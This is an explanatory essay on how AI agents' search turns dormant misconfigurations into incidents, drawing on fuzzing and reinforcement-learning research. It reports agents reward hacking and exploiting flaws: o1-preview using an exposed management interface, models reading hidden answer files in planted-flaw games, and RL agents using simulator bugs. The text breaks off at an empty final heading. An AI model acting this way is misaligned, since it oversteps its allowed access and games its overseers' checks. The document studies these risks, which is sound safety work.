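# How AI Agents' Search Turns Dormant Misconfigurations into Security Incidents

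## Dormant flaws, attack paths and what counts as search

A dormant flaw is a fault or wrong setting in a computer system that has not yet caused harm. Large systems have many of them, and most stay harmless for years because nobody sends the input that would trigger them. AI agents, which are language models that act on computers through software tools, have begun to trigger such flaws while working on tasks people gave them. In 2024, for instance, the target machine in a security exercise failed to start, and OpenAI's o1-preview model got its answer through a management interface that the testers had left open by mistake. The known cases may be scattered accidents, or they may result systematically from the way agents look for solutions. Deciding which requires some definitions and a simple calculation of rates.

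### Agents and their search

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (an LLM is a large language model). Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program on the user's machine sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool, such as running a command. The program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop continues until the model produces a message for the user. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

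When an agent's first attempt fails, its loop becomes a search. For example, an agent repairing a failing software test runs the test, reads the error, edits a file and runs the test again. If the next error is about a missing database, its next calls may go to configuration files, other machines on the network, or a password that a colleague once saved in a text file. Nothing in the loop distinguishes trying a new idea about the code from looking in a new place.

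In *Designing agentic loops*, Willison (2025) calls coding agents "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems". This describes their persistence well, but their search is less blind than "brute force" suggests, because the model chooses each call based on everything in its context, including error messages. Willison also explains why so much of this search runs unattended. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code ask the user by default to approve almost every command, but this makes trial and error much less effective, so people turn the approvals off. They could then run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, or on someone else's computer, but Willison thinks most people accept the risk of doing neither.

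Even a sandbox may cover less than its owner thinks. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own command tool, and that tools the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A user who assumed the sandbox covered those tools too would have a dormant flaw without having broken anything.

### Faults, settings and paths

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for dormant flaws. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault is active when it produces an error and dormant otherwise. A dormant fault becomes active when a particular input, called the "activation pattern", reaches the faulty component. Most internal faults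 alternate between the two states, and how long one stays dormant depends on the fault and on how people use the system. In large programs, most faults that survive development are hard to activate deliberately because they require rare combinations of internal state and external requests.

Engineers describe use by an operational profile: how often each kind of input or action occurs. Write q(a) for the frequency of action a, and let A be the set of actions that would activate a given flaw. The chance that any one action activates it is then

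p = the sum of q(a) over all actions a in A.

Repairing a flaw shrinks A. A new kind of user changes q, and therefore p, even if the code stays the same. Users report the flaws they run into and engineers fix them, so the remaining flaws tend to be where q is very small for ordinary users. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle is more likely to try unusual actions. Fuzzing does this on purpose, flooding a program with odd inputs to expose its bugs.

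Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. The harm doesn't have to be malicious. One definition in the *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, covers weaknesses that an actor or event "may intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger". The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues also includes deliberate but nonmalicious faults, in which an operator tries to overcome an unforeseen situation, or breaks a procedure without realizing what damage could follow. This class describes human actions, so it fits a blocked agent only by analogy, but it fits better than the class for intruders, who mean harm.

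NIST's *misconfiguration* entry defines the term as an incorrect or suboptimal configuration that may lead to vulnerabilities. NIST generally counts misconfigurations as vulnerabilities, though one of its validation programmes keeps the two separate. For agents, it helps to widen the term to any setting, permission or connection that differs from what the operator intended or believed. Under this definition, a network with internet access is misconfigured if somebody runs a test on it believing it has none. Misconfiguration is common enough to rank second in the 2025 Top Ten risks from OWASP, a web-security foundation, up from fifth in 2021, according to MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses.

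Two settings can each look harmless and be dangerous together. Suppose an office printer still has its factory password, which seems harmless because only staff can reach the printer. Later an administrator connects the guest Wi-Fi to it so that visitors can print documents such as boarding passes, which also seems harmless. Now any visitor can use that password to open the printer's administration page and read the scans stored there. NSA and CISA (2023), the US signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, advise organizations to remove default credentials and to put access controls on services, and either measure would have been enough to prevent this.

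The route from guest Wi-Fi to stored scans is an attack path, a sequence of flaws and permissions that leads from a starting point to access nobody meant to grant. *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation* (2026) cites an earlier definition by Levner and Tsadikovich of a path as an ordered sequence of attacker actions. Security analysts draw such paths as attack graphs. The graphs in Singhal and Ou's *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (2011) show every path by which an intruder could penetrate a network step by step, with likelihoods propagated along each one. As Singhal and Ou argue, counting vulnerabilities cannot determine how secure a network is, because its security depends on how they combine. The starting point also matters, and NIST's *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* frames the whole analysis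 as what an intruder could compromise from a given location. Unlike an outside attacker, who has to get in first, a coding agent usually starts inside, with working credentials and a legitimate reason to be there, so its paths can be short.

### Wrong objectives and flawed environments

AI researchers have their own terms for success by an unintended route. Specification gaming, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it, is behaviour that meets the letter of an objective and misses the outcome its designer wanted. Reward hacking is the related term for earning reward, or a passing score, by such a route. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal definition. They compare a proxy reward, which the agent optimizes, with the true reward, which the designer cares about. Reward hacking occurs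 when optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if, for any two policies (rules for choosing actions) π and π′,

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) implies J_true(π′) ≥ J_true(π),

where J is the expected total reward. In words, doing better on the proxy can never mean doing worse at the real thing.

That definition leaves open where the gap between the two rewards comes from, which matters a good deal for dormant flaws. Krakovna and colleagues describe a block-stacking task in which the designers rewarded the height of a red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. The objective was a poor description of stacking, though the simulator worked correctly. In another of their examples, the flaw was in the environment. A bug in the simulator let a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hook its legs together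 and slide along the ground instead.

Krakovna and colleagues think the sliding robot resulted from a mistaken assumption about the environment that the agent could exploit, and that people can easily make the same mistake with real systems. Someone who sets an agent to optimize traffic may assume, most likely without having thought about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

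The two mistakes can be hard to tell apart. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort the cases in *AI Finds A Way* into gamed training signals and broken environment constraints, but say that these categories overlap. They put the boat-racing game CoastRunners under gamed signals. An agent there scored about 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race, by circling a lagoon and hitting the same reappearing targets. The score was a bad stand-in for winning, but the trick would probably have failed if the targets had been laid out slightly differently. Dharna and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can judge a reward without looking at the whole environment. A bad objective can also send an agent towards a genuine flaw. For example, an agent rewarded only for getting a passing grade has reason to look for flaws in the grading software.

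### Reach, use and harm

An incident is an event in which an agent uses a flaw and thereby affects a real system, account or person outside the task's scope. Three things have to happen for that. An agent that opens a file containing a stray password has reached a flaw. If it logs in with the password, it has used the flaw. Whether the login does harm depends on what lies behind it, which might be an empty test machine or a customer's records. IEEE, the engineers' association, makes a similar point about vulnerabilities in general: they do no damage without someone able to exploit them and a path to reach them. As probabilities,

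P(incident) = P(reach) × P(use | reach) × P(harm | reach and use).

This identity holds however closely the stages depend on one another, provided that each later factor is conditional on the earlier ones. It is useful because different people control different factors. Wide search raises the first factor. The second depends heavily on the model's training and instructions, since an agent can notice a flaw and not use it. The third depends mostly on whoever set up the system. When Willison let Claude Code deploy test applications to a hosting company, it used a key that was valid only for a separate account with a five-dollar budget, so misuse of the key could not have cost much.

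The first two factors together give the chance of activation, and an invented example shows how much search can raise it. Suppose ordinary use activates a flaw once in a million actions, while a blocked agent's search activates it once in a thousand. If actions are independent, the chance of at least one activation in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per action. Over 10,000 actions, that is about 1% for ordinary use and 99.995% for search. Ordinary use would need about ten million actions to reach the same chance as search. If one activation in a hundred does harm, the chance of an incident over the same 10,000 actions is about 0.01% for ordinary use and 9.5% for search. Containment therefore still makes incidents much less likely even when activation is nearly certain.

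These figures depend heavily on the independence assumption, which can make them too low or too high. They can be too low because an agent remembers what it has tried. If there are a thousand places to look and it checks each of them once, it is certain to find the flaw within a thousand actions, whereas the formula gives 63%. They can be too high when agents differ. If half of all agents run under permissions that put the flaw out of reach, and the other half activate it once in 500 actions, the average is still one in a thousand, but an agent picked at random has only a 50% chance of activating the flaw in 10,000 actions. The formula also assumes that the agent stays blocked throughout and never gives up, and that nobody notices and repairs the flaw.

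There is also experimental evidence of dependence between activations. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted flaws in text games and used software to flag every use of them. In one experiment, three models each played 20 runs of ten games of the word puzzle Wordle, with memory carried over from game to game and the answer in a hidden file. The models often needed several games to find the file, but once a model had read it, it almost always did so again. Activations therefore come in clusters, so if ten are expected per run, there may be thirty in one run and none in the next two.

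### What "systematically" has to mean

To be testable, the claim that agents "systematically" activate dormant flaws has to predict something that scattered accidents would not produce. Three predictions seem fair: agents activate flaws at a higher rate than ordinary use of the same system does, the rate rises with the amount of search or with how badly the agent is stuck, and the pattern recurs across models and settings. "Systematically" cannot mean "always", because one well-behaved agent would then refute the claim.

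The comparison with ordinary use is the hardest to make, because it requires counting the runs in which nothing happened. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020, and Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Such collections show that the behaviour occurs in many parts of the field, but they don't include the total number of runs, so they cannot give a rate.

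Roth and colleagues tested the effect of obstruction directly. They ran five models on three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with ten games for each combination, and the share of games with a hack rose steadily with difficulty for most models and puzzles. Part of that rise could be due to game length, since a longer puzzle gives an agent more time to explore. Wordle is a better test of obstruction because they made it harder by allowing fewer guesses, which shortens the game. Telling models that they would be punished or replaced for losing made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models hacked less under such threats. Explicit prohibitions lowered the rate for every model but did not bring it to zero.

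The evidence on recurrence is more mixed. Across 21 games and 12 models, every model used some planted flaw, with average rates from 8.5% of runs for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. All 12 models exploited bugs in the games' code in at least 8% of runs. But three models never opened a hidden solution file, and five never read an opponent's leaked instructions, which GLM-5.1 did in 60% of runs. These results support a general tendency to use flaws, but they make it hard to predict which model will use which flaw.

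In these games, the models that won most and least often without hacking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, hacked at almost the same rate (9.5% and 9.0%). This does not rule out the expectation of Krakovna and colleagues that better algorithms find loopholes weaker ones miss. A stronger model may well reach more flaws but use a smaller share of them, and an overall rate cannot separate how many flaws a model reaches from how often it uses them. For hidden files, Roth and colleagues could not have separated the two because they counted any reading of the file as a hack, though they concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity.

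Planted flaws are limited evidence about real systems. Roth and colleagues put theirs where an agent could find them, and the prompts for the 21-game comparison did not forbid looking through the files. They had no comparison group of ordinary users, and a hack could not damage anything outside the game, so the third factor was zero by design. Evidence on harm has to come from real systems, where investigators can usually reconstruct what an agent did but rarely know how many other agents found the same flaw and left it alone.

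## What fuzzing shows about finding dormant faults

Fuzzing tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. It is the best-studied case of automated search finding dormant faults. The programs that generate the inputs, called fuzzers, can count them, including the millions that do nothing, so researchers can calculate how often a search activates a fault. They can't calculate this from anecdotes about agents.

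### Random characters and old bugs

Fuzzing began with a storm. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recount in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that one of them was working from home over a dial-up connection when rain caused noise on the phone line, which kept adding stray characters to the commands. Surprisingly, these characters crashed basic programs that people used every day.

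Miller and colleagues followed this up with a systematic test, published in 1990. A small program called fuzz produced streams of random characters, and scripts fed these to 88 utilities, such as text editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of the Unix operating system. For utilities that run without a user at the keyboard, the streams were between 1,000 and 100,000 characters long. They counted a utility as failing only if it crashed or hung, not if its output was wrong. On the six systems where they tested more than one utility, between 24.5% (12 of 49) and 33.3% (25 of 75) failed. IBM's AIX, which had gone through commercial product testing, had the lowest failure rate, but they judged it as susceptible to these errors as the other versions.

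Many of the bugs were simple, such as writing past the end of an array without checking its length. Some programs followed a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. The VAX allowed this but the Sun 4 did not, so the same fault could stay dormant on one machine and crash the program on the other. One crash in a command shell came from two parts that each worked well enough alone. When the shell could not find an earlier command that the user wanted to repeat, it copied the user's text into an error message, and the routine that printed the message read some of those characters as formatting instructions.

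Unix developers had already seen crashes like these. In an email that McVoy (2022) quotes on a Unix history mailing list, Douglas McIlroy recalls a demonstration in which Dennis Ritchie, one of the system's creators, fed a 2,000-character line to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed, but nobody felt moved to fix them. McIlroy blames the principle that "no real-life input looks like that". This is a claim about the operational profile, the mix of inputs that a system receives, and it was fairly accurate for users who typed carefully over good phone lines.

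*Fuzz Revisited*, a 1995 follow-up from the same group, found that many of the bugs from the first study were still in place after being published. It reported failure rates of 15 to 43% on commercial versions of Unix and 9% on Linux. A dormant fault may therefore be one that people know about but have not thought worth repairing.

Miller, Zhang and Heymann repeated the original fuzz tests about thirty years later in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021). They found that 9 of 74 utilities failed on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on MacOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). Several of the bugs appear to date from 1994 and to have remained in widely distributed software for about 25 years.

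These rates are higher than the 9% for Linux in 1995 and the 7% that the group measured for MacOS in 2006, but the comparison is loose because the largest inputs were 100 kilobytes in the earlier studies and around 100 megabytes in the repeat. Three of the nine Linux failures needed inputs larger than the old maximum, and without them the Linux rate would be about 8%, slightly below the 1995 figure. Four of the twelve MacOS failures also needed larger inputs, and without them the MacOS rate would be 10.5%, still above the 2006 figure. The results show little sign of improvement and only weak evidence that reliability got worse.

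### How a fuzzer uses feedback

Purely random characters rarely get far into a program that expects structured input. When Miller's group sent random data to graphical programs in 1995, most of it exercised only the code that handles incoming messages. Messages with valid fields but random contents got deeper into the programs and exposed more bugs.

Modern fuzzers can reach deeper code without anyone having to describe valid input to them. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Böhme and Falk (2020) describe in *Fuzzing* as one of the two most popular tools of its kind, works in a loop:

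1. It picks a file from a stored collection, which at the start may hold just a few ordinary examples.
2. It makes random changes at random points in the file.
3. It runs the target program on the changed file and records which branches of the code the program takes.
4. If the run takes a new branch, or takes a known branch sufficiently more often than before, AFL adds the file to the collection. Otherwise it discards the file.
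5. It starts again with the enlarged collection.

According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*, AFL records branches using small pieces of code, added to the target, that note each pair of current and previous code locations. Testers often add a second tool that forces a crash whenever the program misuses memory, because such errors can otherwise go unnoticed.

The fourth step can greatly reduce the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a bug lies behind a check for four particular bytes at the start of a file. A blind guess at all four succeeds once in 256⁴ tries, or about 4.3 billion. If the program checks the bytes one after another and takes a new branch each time one is right, a fuzzer that changes one of the four bytes at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next one right. It keeps each success, so it needs about 4,096 tries on average. But if the program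 compares all four bytes in a single step, getting three right produces no new branch, and the fuzzer has to guess all four blindly.

Böhme and Falk report that by 2020 Google had been continuously fuzzing its own and open-source software on more than 25,000 machines, and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser alone. There is little doubt that the basic technique is useful. Claims that a new fuzzer beats older ones need more care, because *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, could not fully reproduce the claims of the papers it retested.

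### Faults that ordinary use almost never triggers

Software with many faults can still work well if most of them rarely cause failures. The best-known data come from Edward Adams, who spent years recording how often individual errors in IBM's products caused failures and published the results in 1984. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) summarizes them. In stable released products, some errors caused a failure every 18 months and others less than once in 5,000 years. More than half caused a failure less than once in 1,500 years. Removing over 60% of the errors could reduce the failure rate by less than 3%.

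These are years of use added up across all installations, so a popular product accumulates them faster. If 1,500 installations run all year, a fault that appears once in 1,500 years of use will turn up somewhere about once a year. Still, an operator with one installation has almost no reason to spend money looking for it.

Mills and colleagues concluded that the reliability of software depends on how people use it as well as on its code. They proposed describing the expected use as a probability distribution, testing with inputs drawn from that distribution, and certifying the average time between failures. The certificate holds only while people use the software as expected, because a fault that causes a failure on average once in 1,500 years of expected use may cause one every week with different inputs.

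We can't estimate how likely that is for agents from Adams's data, which cover errors in large IBM products of the time and include no misconfigurations. The data do show that a system can run for a long time without failing and still contain many faults, most of which leave no sign in its record.

### Estimating what a search has not yet found

In 1989, Miller and colleagues wrote that they could not estimate how many bugs were left in a given program. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, used methods from ecology to estimate something close to this. An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest sees some species many times, some once and some not at all. A fuzzer similarly samples inputs, and each distinct behaviour of the program, such as a path through its code, counts as a species.

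The most useful quantity is the discovery probability U, the chance that the next input shows a behaviour not seen before. The Good-Turing estimate of it is

U ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one input has shown. To see why this works, pick one of the n inputs at random and pretend that it came last. It would have been a discovery only if no other input showed the same behaviour, and the chance of having picked such an input is f₁/n.

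With 20 such behaviours in 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 20/10,000, or 0.2%, so the fuzzer should need about 500 more inputs to find something new. Most new behaviours are harmless, but if no input has caused a crash so far, the first crash would be a new behaviour. The estimated chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore at most 0.2%.

Böhme illustrates this with a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. That gives one new path per 142,000 inputs, or about one every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had turned up exactly once, which gives one new path per 1.3 million inputs, or about one every 15 minutes. By the end of the week, AFL had run 973 million inputs without a single crash. A person opening one image a minute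 without stopping would need about 1,850 years to open that many.

The total number of paths is harder to estimate. One estimator adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of paths already found, where f₂ is the number of paths that exactly two inputs have taken. At 12 hours AFL had found 4,944 paths and f₂ was 70, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. At 24 hours the estimate was about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the first estimate looks too high and the second was too low. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the methods' bias shrank as the number of inputs grew.

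Ecologists' formulas assume that the sampling method stays the same, but AFL changes its method whenever it keeps a promising file. In the same campaign, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after 10 minutes. Extrapolation predicted 71.7% at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributes this jump to AFL's adaptive sampling. One lucky input can reach a part of the program that the earlier data gave no sign of.

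The estimates also cover only inputs that this fuzzer could generate by making its own kinds of changes to its starting files. A residual risk of one in a million for AFL therefore doesn't guarantee that the risk from a human attacker or an agent is as low, because they generate inputs differently.

### New bugs cost more and known ones less

Böhme and Falk tested whether more computers can make up for a fuzzer's increasingly rare discoveries, using more than four years' worth of processor time to run AFL and Google's LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that with twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, with each additional bug multiplying the number required, perhaps by two.

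An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a program has one bug that a random input triggers once in 1,000 tries, another that takes 2,000, another that takes 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs finds roughly one more bug, so the tenth bug takes 512 times as many inputs as the first. But the expected number of inputs for any single bug is fixed, so doubling the number of machines halves the expected time to find it.

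In a larger hypothetical case from Böhme and Falk, 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs in Google's software, and 2.5 million machines then find five more in a month. After Google fixes those five, an attacker with the same fuzzer and 250 million machines should find at most another five.

Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times, so that doubling the machines meant running the same inputs in half the time. This ignores the work of coordinating real machines, which would increase the number needed to find new bugs. The vulnerabilities they counted were known flaws in a Google benchmark of 25 programs, so the fuzzer was rediscovering them. In these simulations, a straight line relating the number of extra vulnerabilities to the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97 to 99% of the variation, though the fit was looser for the code coverage of some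 individual programs.

If agents behaved like fuzzers, doubling their number would roughly double how often they activate flaws they can already find, but would uncover only a few new ones. Most activations would then come from flaws that somebody could have repaired after the first activation. Early reports would therefore be very valuable, even when no harm occurred.

The language models in Roth and colleagues' Wordle experiment also needed little effort to find a flaw again, but for a different reason. A fuzzer finds a known bug again because the odds per input have not changed, whereas the models' memory of earlier games raised their odds. Agents without shared memory would not get this benefit unless someone trained a later model on the successful runs.

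### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Like fuzzers, agents change the mix of inputs that a system receives. The 1994 bugs and Adams's 1,500-year faults are good reasons not to assume that a setting is safe because it has caused no trouble for years, whether the new inputs come from line noise, a fuzzer or an agent.

The rising effort needed to find each new bug is much less certain to carry over to agents, because it depends on random guessing. AFL gets very little information from a run, essentially which branches the program took. An agent may get an error message that names the missing file or the server that refused a connection, and it can read the documentation. AFL might need billions of tries to produce four specific bytes that an agent could look up. A capable model may therefore trigger a fault within a few tries even if random input would almost never reach it.

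On the other hand, agents that run on the same model may all try the same few things. A thousand of them could then try fewer different things than a thousand fuzzers with different random seeds. Adding more agents would mostly find the same faults again, while a new model might find many new ones at once. Böhme and Falk's curves don't show which effect is larger, because they compare the same fuzzer at different speeds.

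The Good-Turing estimate is easier to apply to agents. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme's framework is not tied to any one technique for generating tests. A company could treat each agent run as a sample and each file, account or machine that the agent touches as a species. Suppose that, in 10,000 runs, 20 of these resources were touched by only one run each. The chance that the next run touches something new is at most about 0.2%. This estimate would require complete logs and would hold only for runs under the same conditions, so a different model, a harder task or one extra permission would require a new count. Sudden jumps like the one in the libjpeg-turbo campaign are also likely, because an agent that finds a working password can reach a new set of machines.

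Agents also differ from fuzzers in when they stop. AFL has no task to complete and runs until someone ends the campaign, whereas an agent that solves its task at the first attempt hardly searches. The average amount of searching across all agent runs may therefore look reassuringly low, even though the few agents that get stuck do most of it. Fuzzing is a reasonable model for those few if they don't give up early.

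A fuzzer normally reaches a fault and uses it in the same step, when its input crashes the program. An agent can find a flaw and choose to leave it alone, so crash rates give no estimate of how often agents would use one. Crash rates also don't measure harm. Testers usually run fuzzers in isolation and restart the program for each input, so a crash does almost no damage. An agent may have permissions on live systems, where a file it deletes is still missing when it takes its next step.

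Finally, a fuzzer of this kind can find only the faults its detector recognizes. Miller's group counted crashes and hangs, and AFL's users add checks for memory errors, but most misconfigurations cause none of these. When an agent logs in to a printer with the factory password, the printer is working as designed, so a crash detector would not flag the login.

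## Reinforcement learning agents that learned to exploit environment bugs

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act, scoring the results and making the higher-scoring actions more likely. The score takes the place of a fuzzer's crash detector, so training can find any flaw that raises the score, even if nothing crashes. Unlike fuzzing, training also makes the agent more likely to use the flaw again.

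### How a rare exploit becomes common

In each round of training, the agent makes a batch of attempts at a task, choosing its actions partly at random. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward, such as points in a game or a pass on a software test. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make the actions from higher-reward attempts more likely, whether the reward came from skill or from a bug.

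A simplified example shows how fast this can work. Suppose an agent can either do a task as intended or use an exploit that scores higher, and each update multiplies the odds of the exploit by e, about 2.718. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An agent's network typically computes a number for each option and exponentiates it to get probabilities, so adding 1 to the exploit's number multiplies its odds by e.) If the agent starts out using the exploit with probability p₀, its probability pₙ after n updates satisfies

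pₙ / (1 − pₙ) = eⁿ × p₀ / (1 − p₀).

In this example, the agent initially tries an exploit once in 1,000 attempts. The probability of the exploit rises to about 2% after three updates, 29% after six, 52% after seven and 96% after ten. Someone who watched 100 attempts before training would have had a 90% chance of never seeing it. A rarer start gives little extra protection, since an exploit that begins at one in a million passes 50% after only 14 updates.

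Real training is often much slower at first, because the algorithm can reinforce an exploit only after the agent has tried it. With 1,000 attempts per update, a one-in-1,000 exploit has a 63% chance of appearing in the first batch, but a one-in-a-billion exploit would appear in only about one batch in a million. Anything that makes an agent try more unusual actions therefore raises the chance that it finds a flaw it can exploit for reward.

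The exploit also has to outscore the alternatives, because many algorithms reinforce an attempt according to how far its score exceeds the average of other attempts. If the intended solution already earns full marks, an exploit has no advantage. But if a broken tool makes the task impossible, every proper attempt scores zero, and only an exploit can be reinforced. A few broken tasks could therefore teach an agent to use a flaw that it would never have needed on working ones.

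### Bugs in old video games

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, an alternative to reinforcement learning that follows a similar cycle. In each round, they made 798 copies of a network, added different random noise to each copy's parameters, and let each copy play the game. They combined the changes from the 50 best copies to make the next network, giving the highest scorers the most weight.

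In Q*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of platforms, one of the resulting networks completed the first level and then jumped about, apparently at random. Instead of the game moving on to the second level, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly 1 million points, for reasons that Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain. The previous best score by an algorithm was around 24,000, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues. They add that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know of the bug either, though people had played the game for decades.

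Judging by average scores, only one of three training runs with the same settings found this bug. At an early checkpoint, at most a fifth of the way through training, none of the three averaged more than 8,000 points. Even the network that had learned to use the bug scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which differed only in their starting conditions. If the games were independent, a tester who watched five of them would have had about a one-in-five chance of seeing nothing unusual.

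Exploration matters more in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that an agent acting at random learns little. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced an algorithm that saves the places it has reached, returns to them and explores from there. The algorithm found a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse", which lets the player stay indefinitely in a room where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. Its developers filtered out the runs that triggered the bug and used the best remaining ones for further training.

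The follow-up work, *First return, then explore* (2020), reports a flaw in the software that connects Atari games to learning algorithms. The score in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over when it passes 1 million, and the software treated this as a loss of 1 million points. No earlier algorithm had scored close to enough to trigger the flaw. This supports Krakovna and colleagues' expectation that better algorithms run into problems that weaker ones miss. The agent gained nothing from this flaw. If the developers hadn't patched it, the agent would have learned to avoid high scores.

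Researchers had studied the game for years when *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) described a search that found a previously undocumented bug, which gives an endless loop of reward. The search uses a group of players that act at random. Whenever some of them fail, the algorithm moves them to the position of the most successful survivor, using novelty to break ties.

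### Exploits in simulated physics

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders got a reward of 1 while they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Neither team got a reward for touching the objects.

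After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. Baker and colleagues expected no more new strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the movement controls let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it could move both. The hiders then learned to lock up all the boxes first.

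As with the office printer and the guest Wi-Fi, the problem came from combining two things that seem harmless separately. Agents could push off without touching the ground, and they could grab boxes. The designers knew both rules but hadn't foreseen what they allowed together. The agents took about 91 billion time steps, at 240 per game, to discover it.

The seekers learned to ride boxes only after the hiders had taken away the ramps, which fits the prediction that agents activate more flaws when something blocks them. But by then the seekers had also played hundreds of millions more games, and the extra practice might explain the box riding just as well.

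According to OpenAI's post about the project, it is "quite often the case" that agents exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a list that Krakovna compiled, includes two more exploits from hide-and-seek. Hiders learned to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. More generally, the list reports that agents that plan using a learned model of their environment tend to choose plans that pass through the parts the model gets most wrong. A wide search should produce this result, because a plan that the model greatly overrates can easily score higher than a good plan that it rates correctly.

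Many of the older cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection come from programs that researchers evolved by repeatedly varying them and selecting the best. In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the value rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing.

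Some exploits affected other programs too. In one experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output came to target answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which the scoring code gave perfect marks to every program. In a 1997 student tournament of tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board, an evolved player won many games by choosing squares extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to extend their boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed. These programs worked well against ordinary moves, but the evolved player changed their operational profile, the mix of inputs they received.

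Lehman and colleagues call this "unintended debugging" because it reveals hidden problems. During the development of NERO, a video game in which players train robots, evolution produced a wiggle that let the robots walk up walls. This revealed a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers had to work around before the polished version came out in 2005. Feldt's experience with the aircraft simulator led to proposals for deliberately using evolution to find bugs and explore unusual behaviour in software, which became important early work in search-based software engineering.

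### When the reward is wrong

The boat in CoastRunners won points by circling a lagoon, repeatedly catching fire and crashing into other boats. It exploited no bug, and the game counted its points correctly. Clark and Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. They had included it in an internal benchmark because they assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

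One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the exploit would still work if the software did exactly what its programmers intended. Circling the lagoon in CoastRunners would still work, but the trick that makes the platforms blink in Q*bert presumably would not. A patch can fix Q*bert, while CoastRunners needs a different reward. Clark and Amodei suggest training the agent to imitate human players or adding human feedback. Either might also discourage an agent from using a bug that is still there. Of the three factors behind an incident, a patch addresses the second by preventing the agent from reaching a flaw, and a better reward addresses the third by making the agent less likely to use one.

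This test depends on knowing what the programmers intended, which can be unclear. Another Q*bert network learned to jump off the platforms so that an enemy would follow and die, and it repeated this indefinitely. Chrabaszcz and colleagues explain that killing the enemy earned enough points to regain the lost life, which would make the jump a legal tactic. Lehman and colleagues call it a known bug in which the game fails to count the lost life.

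### Language models that learned to probe their surroundings

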